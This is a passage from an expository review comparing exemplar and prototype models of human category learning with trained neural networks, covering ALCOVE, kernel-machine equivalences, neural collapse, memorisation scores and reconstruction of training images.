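The standard network's attention failure involves the rectangles from Kruschke's 1991 study, which vary in height and line position. Only one of these dimensions matters in a filtration task, while both matter in a condensation task because the category boundary is diagonal. People learn filtration faster, and so does ALCOVE, because its attention weights can emphasise a single dimension but not a diagonal. The standard network learned both tasks equally fast.

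Psychologists call the sudden loss of old knowledge catastrophic forgetting. In a well-known demonstration, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network to add one to other numbers and then trained it to add two. As French's review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999) recounts, the network soon got only 1% of the old sums right, and by fifteen trials on the new sums it got none. People forget too, but gradually. Kruschke's chapter *Category Learning* points out that learning about poisonous mushrooms could be disastrous if it erased what someone knew about edible ones.

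Standard networks forget like this because each hidden unit responds to a large part of the input space, so learning a new item also changes the answers to many old ones. An exemplar unit in ALCOVE responds only near its own position. If a new mushroom has a similarity of 0.008 to an old one, each correction changes the old exemplar's association weight by less than a hundredth as much as the new one's. The protection is incomplete because all exemplars share the same attention weights, so a new task that requires attention to a different dimension will still disturb old answers.

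Sensitivity to linear boundaries is a fault in a model of human category learning, as the six problems illustrate. Students needed about 40 more trials to learn Type IV, which is linearly separable, than Type II, which is not. A model that learns linear boundaries especially easily would tend to reverse that order.

Kruschke argued for "quasi-local" representations in general, not just exemplars, combined with learned attention and error-driven learning. In a quasi-local representation, each unit responds to a limited region of the space. As in the covering-map version of ALCOVE, these units need not sit on training items. Kruschke also showed that a network built from the S-shaped hidden units of standard backpropagation can approximate ALCOVE's behaviour.

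### Rules, exceptions and expectations

ALCOVE has difficulty accounting for how people learn rules. Choi, McDaniel and Busemeyer (1993), in *Incorporating prior biases in network models of conceptual rule learning*, tested network models on data from a 1974 experiment on logical rules. People found conjunctive rules, such as "red and square", the easiest. They found biconditional rules, in which an item belongs if it is both red and square or neither red nor square, the hardest. The original ALCOVE did not fit these data, and neither did Gluck and Bower's network with combination units or a set of backpropagation networks.

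ALCOVE fitted the data well after Choi and colleagues built people's known preferences among rules into its weights. The association weights normally start at zero, so the original network has no initial bias towards any kind of rule. People expect some kinds of rule before training begins, and a record of the training items cannot supply those expectations. Choi's later dissertation, *Evaluating categorization and connectionistic models of conceptual rule learning*, reports that ALCOVE fitted new rule-learning data better than both the network with combination units and RULEX, a model that forms simple rules and memorises exceptions to them.

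Learning exceptions to a rule is a harder test. English-speaking children are often said to use common irregular verbs such as "went" correctly at first, then say "goed" for a while, and finally return to "went". Kruschke gave ALCOVE an analogous problem in which most items followed a rule on one dimension and two exceptions appeared four times as often as the other items. The network did better on the exceptions at first because their associations grew faster. As attention moved away from the irrelevant dimension, it came to do better on the rule-following items. The mixture of training items stayed the same throughout, whereas an earlier network model of verb learning had needed a change in its training set to produce such stages. Kruschke had no human data for this problem and called the result only a "provocative demonstration".

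In *Learning of rules that have high-frequency exceptions*, Kruschke and Erickson (1994) collected human data on a problem of this kind and proposed a hybrid model in place of ALCOVE alone. One part learns a rule, another works like ALCOVE, and a gate learns which part to rely on for each item. They developed the hybrid into ATRIUM, which they published in 1998. In their experiments, people often applied the rule to new items outside the range of the training items, even when the nearest training item was an exception. Exemplar models have trouble explaining this because they give the nearest exemplar the most influence. Kruschke, who created ALCOVE, thus concluded that exemplar memory is only part of how people learn categories like these.

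### Similar results without exemplar units

Kenneth Kurtz's DIVA ("divergent autoencoder") directly challenges the idea that ALCOVE succeeds because it stores exemplars. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. In DIVA, all the categories share one hidden layer, but each has its own set of output units. During training, the network learns to reproduce each item through the output units for that item's category. To classify a new item, it runs the item through every category's output units and favours the category whose units reproduce it best.

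DIVA has no exemplar units or attention weights, but Kurtz found that it gives excellent fits to data from the six problems and from Medin and Schaffer's categories, and that it resists catastrophic forgetting. A good fit to these data therefore can't establish that a model or a person stores exemplars. However, DIVA's task differs from a standard network's, because it learns what the members of each category look like as well as how to tell the categories apart.

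Adding a hidden layer may also be enough to overcome the attention failure. In *Attentional Bias in Human Category Learning*, Hanson, Caglar and Hanson (2018) tested two backpropagation networks on Kruschke's rectangles. One had a single hidden layer of eight units, and the other had another hidden layer of three. The single-layer network again learned filtration and condensation equally fast, but the deeper one learned filtration faster, as people do. Neither network had attention weights or units assigned to exemplars.

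The deeper network did not match people in other respects. It stayed near chance for a long time before improving, while people improved from the start. It trained for 2,000 trials, compared with 50 for the shallow network. Hanson and colleagues attribute some of this slowness to the small number of hidden units. The deeper network reproduced the order of difficulty, a much weaker achievement than ALCOVE's fit to the learning curves for the six problems.

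Hanson and colleagues also used computer-generated faces that looked like photographs, and this time even the network with one hidden layer learned the filtration task faster. This is only weak evidence of selective attention, because faces in the same category were much more alike in the filtration task than in the condensation task (average correlations of 0.89 and 0.65), and faces in different categories were less alike (0.32 and 0.42). Almost any learner that relies on similarity would find such categories easier, whether or not it could attend to particular features.

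### Learning the six problems from images

In all the studies of the six problems described so far, researchers gave the model its dimensions. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2021), in *Modeling artificial category learning from pixels*, tested whether a model could reproduce the human order from images. They passed pictures of the items through convolutional networks, the standard kind of deep network for images, and gave the resulting features to ALCOVE. This combination reproduced the human order only in limited cases, but more often than two models that lacked some of ALCOVE's components.

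A likely obstacle is that ALCOVE can shift attention only along the dimensions it receives. People see shape, colour and size as separate dimensions, but a deep network may spread each of them over hundreds of features, and many of these features may respond to all three. ALCOVE could not then ignore size by changing a few attention weights. Whatever the cause, the study tests ALCOVE on a deep network's features, so it does not show that the deep network itself classifies by exemplars.

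Newer work obtains human-like learning by first training networks on suitable tasks. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) describes a network that was first trained on many concepts generated from logical rules. When it then learned the six problems, their order of difficulty was the same as for people, except that Type II was harder than Type III at some settings. It did less well on a category structure from 1982, explaining 56% of the variance in people's final judgements, compared with 95% for the statistical model of rule learning that had supplied its training concepts.

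*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) trains a network on practice problems that a large language model wrote to resemble real-world tasks. The tests include a replication of the six problems, Smith and Minda's categories and the 5-4 structure. Across these and other learning tasks, the network predicted people's successive choices better than several established psychological models. It learns a new category from the examples in its input while its weights stay fixed, so its success is little evidence about whether a network stores training examples in its weights.

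### Why this does not make ordinary networks exemplar-based

ALCOVE is an exemplar-based neural network that learns as people do, but the experiments do not support the conclusion that neural networks in general probably rely on exemplars. Kruschke built the exemplar units into ALCOVE, so its reliance on exemplars was not a result of training.

The 1993 comparisons are also evidence that ordinary backpropagation networks do not work like ALCOVE. If they did, the ordinary network tested should have shown the same attention to single dimensions and resistance to forgetting, but it failed where ALCOVE succeeded.

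However, these failures don't prove that ordinary networks never use exemplars. The network Kruschke trained on the rectangles had a single layer of eight hidden units and only eight items to learn, whereas a modern image classifier has many layers and millions of weights. Image classifiers also usually train on the same photographs many times in shuffled order, so the conditions that cause catastrophic forgetting don't arise during ordinary training.

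Even if a modern classifier reproduced every human result that ALCOVE does, that would not show that the classifier is exemplar-based. DIVA reproduces many of those results without exemplar units, so models that store categories in very different ways can give human-like answers. Evidence that a trained classifier is exemplar-based has to come from what its weights preserve about individual training images and from how its answers change when particular images are left out of training.

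## What it would mean for a trained network to be exemplar-based

Someone who calls a trained network exemplar-based may mean that an exemplar model predicts the network's outputs, that the network stores individual training examples, or that its outputs depend on particular examples.

### Networks built to keep examples or averages

It is easy to tell whether some systems store examples. A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps a list of labelled examples, which Zubek and Kuncheva call an explicit representation of the categories. They contrast it with an ordinary neural network, whose categories are implicit in its structure and weights.

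Two neural network designs that learn new classes from a few labelled images also keep explicit representations. Both first turn the images into feature vectors. A matching network, which Oriol Vinyals and colleagues introduced in 2016, keeps the vector of every labelled image. In its basic form, it gives each class a probability equal to its share of the total similarity, as the GCM does. A prototypical network, which Jake Snell, Kevin Swersky and Richard Zemel introduced in 2017, averages the vectors of each class and compares a new image with the averages. With one labelled image per class, the average is that image's vector, so the two designs differ only in how they measure similarity.

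A matching network is exemplar-based only with respect to those few labelled images. It learned the weights of its feature layers from many other images, which it does not store.

A network can also match an exemplar model's predictions exactly without having a separate unit for each example, as ALCOVE does. Ashby and Rosedahl (2017), in *A Neural Interpretation of Exemplar Theory*, describe one with a fixed array of sensory units, each tuned to one possible stimulus, and one response unit per category. After each correct answer, every sensory unit's connection to the winning response unit grows in proportion to the sensory unit's activity. The connection from unit $k$ to category A therefore ends up proportional to

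$$\sum_{j \in A} n_j\, s(k,j)$$

where $n_j$ is the number of correct trials with example $j$ and $s$ is similarity. When stimulus $k$ appears again, the network only has to use that one connection, whose strength is already the total that the GCM would calculate from stored memories. With the right kind of noise in the response units, the response probabilities are also identical.

The proof requires some biologically implausible assumptions, such as that the network doesn't learn from errors. Ashby and Rosedahl dropped several of these assumptions in simulations, and the GCM still explained at least 98% of the variance in the network's responses.

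### Two ways to read a linear classifier

The storage question is harder to answer for networks that learn only weights, as a linear classifier with two weights illustrates. Suppose it is trained on two positive examples, (3,1) and (1,1), and two negative ones, (−1,1) and (−3,1). It classifies an input as positive if the weighted sum of the input's two values is above zero.

The weights start at zero, so every example initially scores zero and the errors are all the same size. The first step of gradient descent therefore adds the same multiple of each positive example and subtracts the same multiple of each negative one:

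$$w \propto (3,1) + (1,1) - (-1,1) - (-3,1) = (8,0)$$

We can calculate the classifier's score for the input (1,5) in three ways. The first treats the weights as a template and takes their dot product with the input, $(8,0)\cdot(1,5) = 8$. The second compares the input with each training example. The dot products are 8 and 6 for the positive examples and 4 and 2 for the negative ones, so the score is $8 + 6 - 4 - 2 = 8$. The third uses the category averages, (2,1) and (−2,1). Their dot products with the input are 7 and 3, and doubling the difference, because each category has two examples, gives 8 again.

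The template and the comparison with examples continue to agree as training goes on. Each step adds some multiple of each training input to the weights, so if $\beta_i$ is the total multiple of example $x_i$, then

$$w\cdot x = \Big(\sum_i \beta_i x_i\Big)\cdot x = \sum_i \beta_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

*Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions* (2022) includes a proof of this equivalence for gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero. Any other starting weights add a term that does not come from any training example.

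No test of the classifier's outputs can show which reading is right, because both describe the same function. The classifier's answers depend on all four examples, but it stores only the weights 8 and 0. Nobody could recover the examples from those weights, because training on just (4,0) as a positive example and (−4,0) as a negative one would give the same result.

The comparison with examples also differs from the one in psychologists' exemplar models, because a dot product does not fall off with distance. The nearest training example to (1,5) is (1,1), but (3,1) contributes more to the score. A positive example at (30,1), much farther from the input, would contribute 35.

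### Where the readings come apart

The weights match the category averages only while every example counts equally. As training continues, the examples nearest the boundary have larger errors, so gradient descent gives them more weight. A support vector machine takes this to an extreme. It chooses the boundary with the widest possible gap between the two categories, and only the examples at the edge of the gap, called support vectors, affect the result. Here they are (1,1) and (−1,1), and

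$$w = \tfrac12(1,1) - \tfrac12(-1,1) = (1,0)$$

If the example (3,1) moves to (3,5), the support vector machine does not change, because that example is still well away from the boundary. But the positive average moves from (2,1) to (2,3), which tilts the boundary of a classifier that uses averages. The input (1,−1) is now nearer to the negative average, so that classifier classifies it as negative, while the support vector machine classifies it as positive.

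A support vector machine of this kind therefore depends on a few borderline examples, which are often the least typical members of their categories. But its weights form a single template, so the support vectors are no longer needed once the weights have been calculated.

Replacing the dot product with a similarity that falls off with distance makes a bigger difference. The table compares two inputs with the original positive examples, (3,1) and (1,1), first by dot product and then by the Gaussian similarity $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is straight-line distance.

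| Input | Dot product: sum over examples | Dot product: twice the average's | Gaussian: sum over examples | Gaussian: twice the average's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1), the average | 10 | 10 | 0.74 | 2.00 |
| (3,1), an example | 14 | 14 | 1.02 | 0.74 |

With dot products, an input's summed similarity to the examples equals its similarity to their average times the number of examples. With Gaussian similarity, the sum is higher at the remembered example than at the average, while similarity to the average is higher at the average, so no rescaling can make the two measures agree.

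However, a template can exist even for a nonlinear similarity. A similarity measure is called a kernel if it equals a dot product between feature vectors, $K(x,y) = \phi(x)\cdot\phi(y)$. Gaussian similarity is a kernel, so in its feature space a sum of similarities to the examples is again a dot product with a single vector. That space has infinitely many dimensions, so a program can't store the vector as a list of numbers and normally keeps the examples instead. If the feature space has finitely many dimensions, the program can store the vector and delete the examples.

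Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann explain in *Does Cognitive Science Need Kernels?* that this is why kernel methods are related both to exemplar models and to perceptrons, which are simple linear classifiers. A deep classifier's last step is linear in a finite set of features, so it too may be interpretable as both an exemplar model and a linear classifier.

### Training images in the last layer

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, derived the comparison with examples for the last layer of a deep network. Suppose training minimises the average loss over $n$ images plus a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared last-layer weights. If training reaches a point where the gradient is zero, the pull of the images exactly balances the pull of the penalty. Solving for the weights of class $k$ gives

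$$w_k = \sum_i \beta_{ik} h_i \qquad z_k(x) = \sum_i \beta_{ik}\,\big(h_i\cdot h(x)\big) \qquad \beta_{ik} = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial z_{ik}}$$

where $h_i$ is the last-layer feature vector of training image $i$, $L_i$ is its loss and $z_{ik}$ is its score for class $k$. The class score is therefore a weighted sum over all the training images.

For the usual classification loss, an image of class $k$ has weight $\beta_{ik} = (1-p_{ik})/2\lambda n$, where $p_{ik}$ is the probability the network gives to that class. Difficult images therefore have the most weight, as in a support vector machine. An image whose correct class gets probability 0.9 has a hundred times the weight of one whose correct class gets 0.999.

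The weights can be negative as well as positive. In one case, a network labelled an antelope as a deer. Yeh and colleagues looked at the training images that most lowered the "antelope" score. Many of these showed an antelope with another animal and were labelled as the other animal.

Yeh and colleagues also tested the formula on an already trained network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They first retrained the last layer, with the penalty, to imitate the network's original outputs. The weighted sums over training images then matched the network's output probabilities almost perfectly. This match shows that the retraining worked, but it isn't independent evidence that the original network compares images.

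The retraining matters because, as *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (2023) notes, a network's own last-layer weights may not be a weighted sum of its training images' features. But when there are far more images than features, such a sum usually exists for almost any set of weights, even a random one. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images, while a last layer typically has at most a few thousand features. We therefore learn little about the network from the fact that such a sum exists. The theorem is useful because it gives particular values of $\beta_{ik}$.

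The formula also leaves out part of the training images' influence. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes how the method applies the linear analysis only to the last layer. Training images also shaped the earlier layers, which produce the features, so $\beta_{ik}$ does not measure the effect of retraining the whole network without image $i$.

### The kernel-machine argument

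*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) extends the comparison with training examples to all of a network's layers. A kernel machine scores an input by a weighted sum of its similarities to training examples, plus a constant: $\sum_i \beta_i K(x,x_i) + b$.

The argument follows what one training step does to the network's other answers. Let $f(x)$ be the network's output for $x$, and let $\nabla f(x)$ list how much that output would change per unit change in each weight. A small step of size $\eta$ on example $i$ changes the weights by $-\eta L'_i\,\nabla f(x_i)$, where $L'_i$ is the slope of the loss for that example. The output for $x$ then changes by about

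$$-\eta\, L'_i\; \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x_i)$$

The dot product at the end is the tangent kernel, $K_t(x,x_i)$. It is large when $x$ and $x_i$ are sensitive to the same weights, so that learning about one changes the answer to the other. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives

$$f_{\text{final}}(x) = f_{\text{initial}}(x) - \sum_i \int L'_i(t)\,K_t(x,x_i)\,dt$$

Domingos then multiplies and divides each term by the path kernel, which is the tangent kernel added up over training. The result looks like a kernel machine, with the initial network as $b$. Domingos concludes that a deep network's weights are "effectively a superposition of the training examples" and doubts that deep learning really discovers new representations.

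The theorem is exact only in the limit of infinitely small steps, and $\beta_i$ and $b$ depend on the input $x$, as Domingos acknowledges. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, object that under the usual definition of a kernel machine, the example weights can't depend on the input. They also found that training steps of realistic size depart from the smooth path enough to cause significant errors. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, trace the dependence on $x$ to the multiplication and division, as does *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022). Courtois and colleagues explain that without these operations, the exact result is that the network's rate of change at each moment is a kernel machine.

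Later work has repaired much of this. Bell and colleagues obtain an exact formula for finite steps by fixing each training example's gradient at the start of a step and averaging the test input's gradient along the step. This gives one kernel machine per step, and for classifiers these combine into a single one if the network's outputs are log-probabilities, because the slope of the loss is then constant. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the approach to training on random batches and to Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent. Its formula describes the network's average output over the random choice of batches, with an error proportional to the step size. The formula assumes a smooth network, so it does not cover networks that replace negative values with zero.

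The mathematics is sound in its repaired forms, but it does not show that deep networks are exemplar-based in the psychologists' sense. Suppose a network has a single weight $\theta$ and outputs $\theta$ whatever the input. If gradient descent trains it on the heights of ten dogs using squared error, $\theta$ settles at their average. The theorem covers this network too. Its gradient is 1 for every input, so the path kernel assigns every input the same similarity to all ten dogs. The formula therefore expresses the output as a comparison with ten examples, even though the network stores only their average.

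We also learn little from the formula about whether a trained network stores its examples. To calculate the exact kernel, Bell and colleagues need the training set and the network's weights at every step of training, but a finished network's file contains only the final weights. Domingos argues that all the examples remain in the weights in superposed form, but the linear classifier's weights, (8,0), are a superposition of four examples, and nobody can recover those examples from the weights.

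The shape of the kernel is a better indication of whether a network is exemplar-based. If an input's kernel values are high for a few training images and near zero for the rest, the network works much like an exemplar model. If they are about equal for all the members of a class, summing over the examples is close to comparing the input with a class average. In small experiments, Guo and colleagues found that the kernel came to reflect the classes during training, so training changes which examples count as similar. They also note that real networks substantially outperform versions whose kernel stays fixed at its initial state.

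Domingos suggests that the theorem explains why networks do badly on inputs far from their training examples. Courtois and colleagues tested this by training networks to fill in shapes from their outlines. One network was almost perfect on shapes like those in its training set but failed on very different ones. They then built a small network for a one-dimensional version of the task, in which rows of 128 pixels contained marked boundary points. After training on rows with 10 such points, a version with enough units had an error of about $10^{-7}$ on rows with 20. A slight change to the network's design stopped it from learning the task. A network that is approximately a kernel machine can therefore either learn a general procedure or fail outside its training examples.

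### Superimposed memories

The idea of superposed examples is older than deep learning. Knapp and Anderson (1983), in *A Theory of Categorization Based on Distributed Memory Storage*, proposed a model in which memories share the same connections and lose their separate identities. Each stimulus produces a pattern of activity $f_i$ across many units, and learning adds that pattern to the total for its category. The model puts a new stimulus in the category whose total has the largest dot product with the new pattern. If $p$ is the average pattern and $d_i$ is how far example $i$ deviates from it, the total after $n$ examples is

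$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i = n\,p + \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

When a model is trained on many randomly chosen examples, their deviations from the average pattern largely cancel, and the model behaves as if it had been trained on the average pattern $n$ times. The deviations cancel less when there are only a few examples, so the model favours inputs that resemble those particular examples.

The sum of the $n$ patterns seen is always $n$ times their average, so this exemplar-like behaviour depends on how the model codes stimuli. In Knapp and Anderson's simulations of dot patterns, each dot produces a peak of activity that falls off exponentially with distance. The average of two such peaks differs from a single peak halfway between them, and it has two separate peaks if the dots are far apart. Knapp and Anderson call a memory built from a few examples "lumpy".

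They work through the case of four example dots at equal distances $r$ from a central prototype dot, forming a square around it. With $r$ in units of the distance over which activity falls to 37% (that is, $1/e$), the memory's strength at the two kinds of location is

$$\text{centre: } 4e^{-r} \qquad\quad \text{each example: } 1 + 2e^{-\sqrt2\,r} + e^{-2r}$$

At $r = 0.5$ the memory is strongest at the prototype, which it never stored, with a value of 2.43 there and 2.35 at the examples. At $r = 2$ it is strongest at the examples, with a value of 1.14 there and 0.54 at the prototype. The two values are equal at about $r = 0.69$. The same storage rule can therefore look like a prototype model or an exemplar model, depending on how much the examples vary as well as how many there are.

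Knapp and Anderson then tested people on three categories of dot patterns, which had 1, 6 and 24 training examples. They showed each category 24 times in total and analysed data from 15 participants. As the number of examples rose, people did worse on the old patterns and better on new patterns and unseen prototypes. A simulation with similar patterns reproduced this trend, using a fall-off distance they had estimated from other people's similarity ratings.

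The experiment supports Knapp and Anderson's model of human memory but doesn't rule out others. They admit that a pure prototype model predicts much the same results, because the average of one example is that example, and the average of 24 is close to the true prototype. They add that the context model can also explain the effect of the number of examples. Still, their model is a clear case of a network that has neither separate exemplars nor a separately calculated prototype.

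### Evidence for each sense

Any trained network depends on its training examples, so to tell whether one is exemplar-based, we can look at how that dependence varies from one input to another. Suppose a class has 1,000 members and a classifier stores only their average. Removing one member moves the average by 1/999 of that member's distance from it, so the members farthest from the average have the most influence, whether or not they resemble the test input. In an exemplar model where similarity falls steeply with distance, removing the one training image that closely resembles the test input can remove nearly all the support for the right answer, while hardly affecting inputs elsewhere in the class.

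A system can be said to store examples if it keeps a separate record of each one, as a nearest-neighbour classifier does, or if it blends them in a way that still lets someone recover individual examples.

| Sense of "exemplar-based" | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| An exemplar model predicts the outputs | It predicts answers to new inputs better than models with one or several prototypes per class, especially for inputs near an unusual training example | A good fit by an exemplar model alone |
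| The network keeps separate records | Particular units respond to one training example and its close neighbours, and disabling them harms only those answers | A formula that rewrites the output as a sum over examples |
| The weights preserve individual examples in blended form | Someone can reconstruct particular training images from the weights, including details that other members of the class lack | Reconstructed images that merely look typical of the class |
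| Outputs depend on particular examples | Retraining without an image changes the answers to that image and its close neighbours far more than other answers | Any change at all after the removal, since a class average would also move |

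## Class averages and single examples in trained deep classifiers

Trained deep classifiers show signs of both prototypes and exemplars. The main evidence for prototypes is that the last-layer features of each class cluster around the class average late in training. The evidence for exemplars comes from experiments in which researchers scrambled the training labels, left out particular images, or recovered training images from the weights.

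### Features that gather at the class average

Researchers usually go on training a classifier after it gets every training image right, because its probabilities for the correct classes can still rise. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this period and found that the last-layer features settle into a simple, symmetrical arrangement. They named the process neural collapse. Let $\mu_k$ be the average feature vector of the training images in class $k$, $\mu_G$ the average over all classes, and $C$ the number of classes. Neural collapse has four properties:

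1. The features of the training images in each class converge on $\mu_k$, so the variation within classes shrinks towards zero.
2. The class averages become equally distant from $\mu_G$ and spread out as evenly as possible. Seen from $\mu_G$, the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches $-1/(C-1)$. Three classes end up 120 degrees apart, ten classes about 96 degrees, and a thousand classes almost exactly 90.
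3. The weights of the final step line up with the class averages, so that $w_k$ becomes proportional to $\mu_k - \mu_G$.
4. The network comes to choose the class whose average is nearest to the input's features.

The fourth property follows from the second and third. As in the Gaussian version of the prototype model, the squared term in the input's features $h$ cancels when the classes are compared. When the averages are equally far from $\mu_G$, the average nearest to $h$ has the largest dot product $(\mu_k-\mu_G)\cdot(h-\mu_G)$. If the constants $b_k$ account for measuring features from $\mu_G$, this dot product ranks the classes in the same order as the class scores.

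Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks, using three standard designs and seven sets of labelled images, ranging from MNIST (handwritten digits) to ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). Every class in a set had the same number of training images, and training used no data augmentation (random changes such as flips and crops). All four properties emerged as training went on. They checked the fourth on test images, and the share that the network and the nearest-average rule classified differently fell towards zero. Test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points after the networks had fitted their training images. It fell in three of the 21 combinations of design and dataset, in one case from 65.0% to 62.4% on ImageNet.

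Neural collapse is the best evidence that trained classifiers hold prototypes. A prototype model uses the same nearest-average rule, and the third property means that the final weights record the directions of the class averages. However, full collapse removes the difference between the prototype and exemplar models in this layer. If all $n$ training images of a class have the same features $\mu_k$, an exemplar model's summed similarity is $n\,s(h,\mu_k)$, which is $n$ times the prototype model's. The two models therefore make the same predictions when the classes are of equal size. Neural collapse also doesn't explain how the earlier layers bring an unusual image to its class average, which they might do by recognising that particular image.

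### Where the collapse is incomplete

The features of new images cluster less tightly around the class averages than those of training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows this with a standard network on CIFAR-10. It also describes several settings in which more collapse on the training images went with worse performance on test images or new tasks. This is compatible with Papyan and colleagues' check of the nearest-average rule, because a new image's features can be far from every average and still be closest to that of the class the network chooses. However, in *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025), training a three-layer network on classes that are already well separated produces both collapse and low test error, and the test error shrinks as the training set grows.

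*Unpacking Softmax* (2025) reviews findings that hidden layers collapse to some degree, usually more in later layers than in earlier ones, but not in every network design. If some classes have far fewer images than others, the averages of the small classes can merge into a single point. Strong data augmentation often prevents a network from reaching the terminal phase.

Whether a network can reach this arrangement also depends on the number of classes. Points that are all the same distance from one another need almost as many dimensions as there are points. A plane can hold at most three such points, and three-dimensional space at most four. Papyan and colleagues' definition therefore assumes at least as many features as classes, and a network with far more classes than features cannot reach the arrangement exactly.

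Wrong labels make collapse harder to interpret. If a network fits a cat photograph mislabelled "dog" and its features collapse completely, the cat's features end up at the average for the "dog" class. Collapse therefore reflects the labels the network has learned, whether or not it learned them from anything the images share. Papyan and colleagues knew that several of their datasets contained such errors, so they counted the terminal phase from 99.9% training accuracy (99.6% for ImageNet) instead of 100%.

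The last layer can also retain information about individual images. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every ImageNet training image one of 100,000 random labels in addition to its real class. They then trained an extra linear layer to predict the random labels from the last-layer features, without letting it affect the rest of the network. By the end of training, the extra layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. About 13 unrelated images shared each label, so the layer could succeed only by using information specific to individual images. It failed when the network had random weights, and it did much better with features from late layers than from the first.

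The ImageNet network got only about 93% of its training images right, so it had not reached the terminal phase. But in wide enough networks, the extra layer reached 100% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. So features can vary little within a class, compared with the distance between classes, and still identify each image. The extra layer can recover this information, but the network's own final step may not use it.

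### Networks can learn random labels

In the classic demonstration that deep networks can memorise, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones and trained networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels (*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, 2016). The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, but their error on test images was 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes. Images that share a random label have nothing else in common that sets them apart from the other images, so a network can fit the labels only by learning each image's label individually.

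A network's ability to fit random labels is weak evidence about what it does with real labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) draws the narrower conclusion that the network is not restricted to simple functions, so such a restriction cannot explain why the same network classifies new images well after training on real labels.

In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), researchers trained networks on random labels and then on a fresh set of images. The first stage sometimes helped with the second, so the networks must have learned something general about images rather than only memorising individual ones. In other cases, the first stage hurt because the later layers had become too specialised.

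### Leaving out single images

To find out how much networks memorise when the labels are real, researchers can compare networks that trained on an image with networks that did not. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the memorisation score of training image $i$ as

$$\text{mem}(i) = P(i \text{ correct} \mid i \text{ in training}) - P(i \text{ correct} \mid i \text{ left out})$$

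If networks classify an image correctly 95% of the time when they were trained on it and 20% of the time when they weren't, the image's score is 0.75. The influence of a training image on a test image is the difference in accuracy on the test image between networks trained with and without the training image.

Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images. Each image was in the training set of about 2,800 networks and missing from about 1,200, so they could use the same networks to estimate the effect of leaving out any image. Leaving out each image in turn would have taken millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang did the same for MNIST and, with 2,000 networks, for ImageNet.

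They then looked for pairs in which a training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on a test image of the same class.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in these pairs | 33 (0.33%) | 888 (8.88%) | 1,462 (2.92%) |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

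Feldman and Zhang checked the CIFAR-100 pairs by training new networks without the influential images, which made up at most about 2% of the training set. Overall test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, and this drop accounts for nearly all of the overall decline.

An exemplar model predicts this pattern, and a model with one average per class does not. But a model with several prototypes per class can also predict it if some prototypes come from a single image, as new clusters in SUSTAIN do.

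Some of the pairs exist because of how people collected the images. When the influence was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. More than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of these looked very similar but didn't come from the same series. The list of pairs also varies somewhat by chance. When Feldman and Zhang ran the selection twice on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 networks each time, about 82% of the pairs in each list were also in the other.

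Becker and colleagues point out that the memorisation score can miss images the network has memorised. If two training images look alike but differ from everything else in their class, leaving one out has little effect because the other remains. Both then get low scores even if the network has memorised both.

Feldman and Zhang also tested where in the network memorisation happens. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its features fixed, and retrained only the final linear step on random subsets of the images. Only 38 training images then had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when whole networks were trained on the subsets. The fixed features already placed the memorised images close to other images of their class, so the final step could classify them correctly without training on them.

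This result explains how neural collapse and memorisation can occur in the same network. The earlier layers learn to move an unusual image towards its class average, and the final step then classifies it like any other member of the class. Methods that examine only the last layer, such as Yeh and colleagues' weighted sums over training images, will therefore miss most of the memorisation.

### Recovering training images from the weights

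A network's answers can depend on a training image that nobody could reconstruct from the network's weights, but Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) showed in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* that reconstruction is possible for some small classifiers. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each to sort 500 small photographs into animals and vehicles. After a million passes through the photographs, the networks classified 77.6% of test images correctly.

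The method relies on a theorem about networks with two classes. For certain designs, long training brings the weights close to a solution, up to overall scale, of

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla f(x_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of all the weights, $y_i$ is +1 or −1 depending on the class of training image $x_i$, and $\nabla f(x_i)$ is the same list of sensitivities as in the kernel-machine argument. The numbers $\lambda_i$ are never negative, and they are zero except for images on the margin, which are the ones the network classifies correctly by the smallest amount. These images play the same role as the support vectors in a support vector machine.

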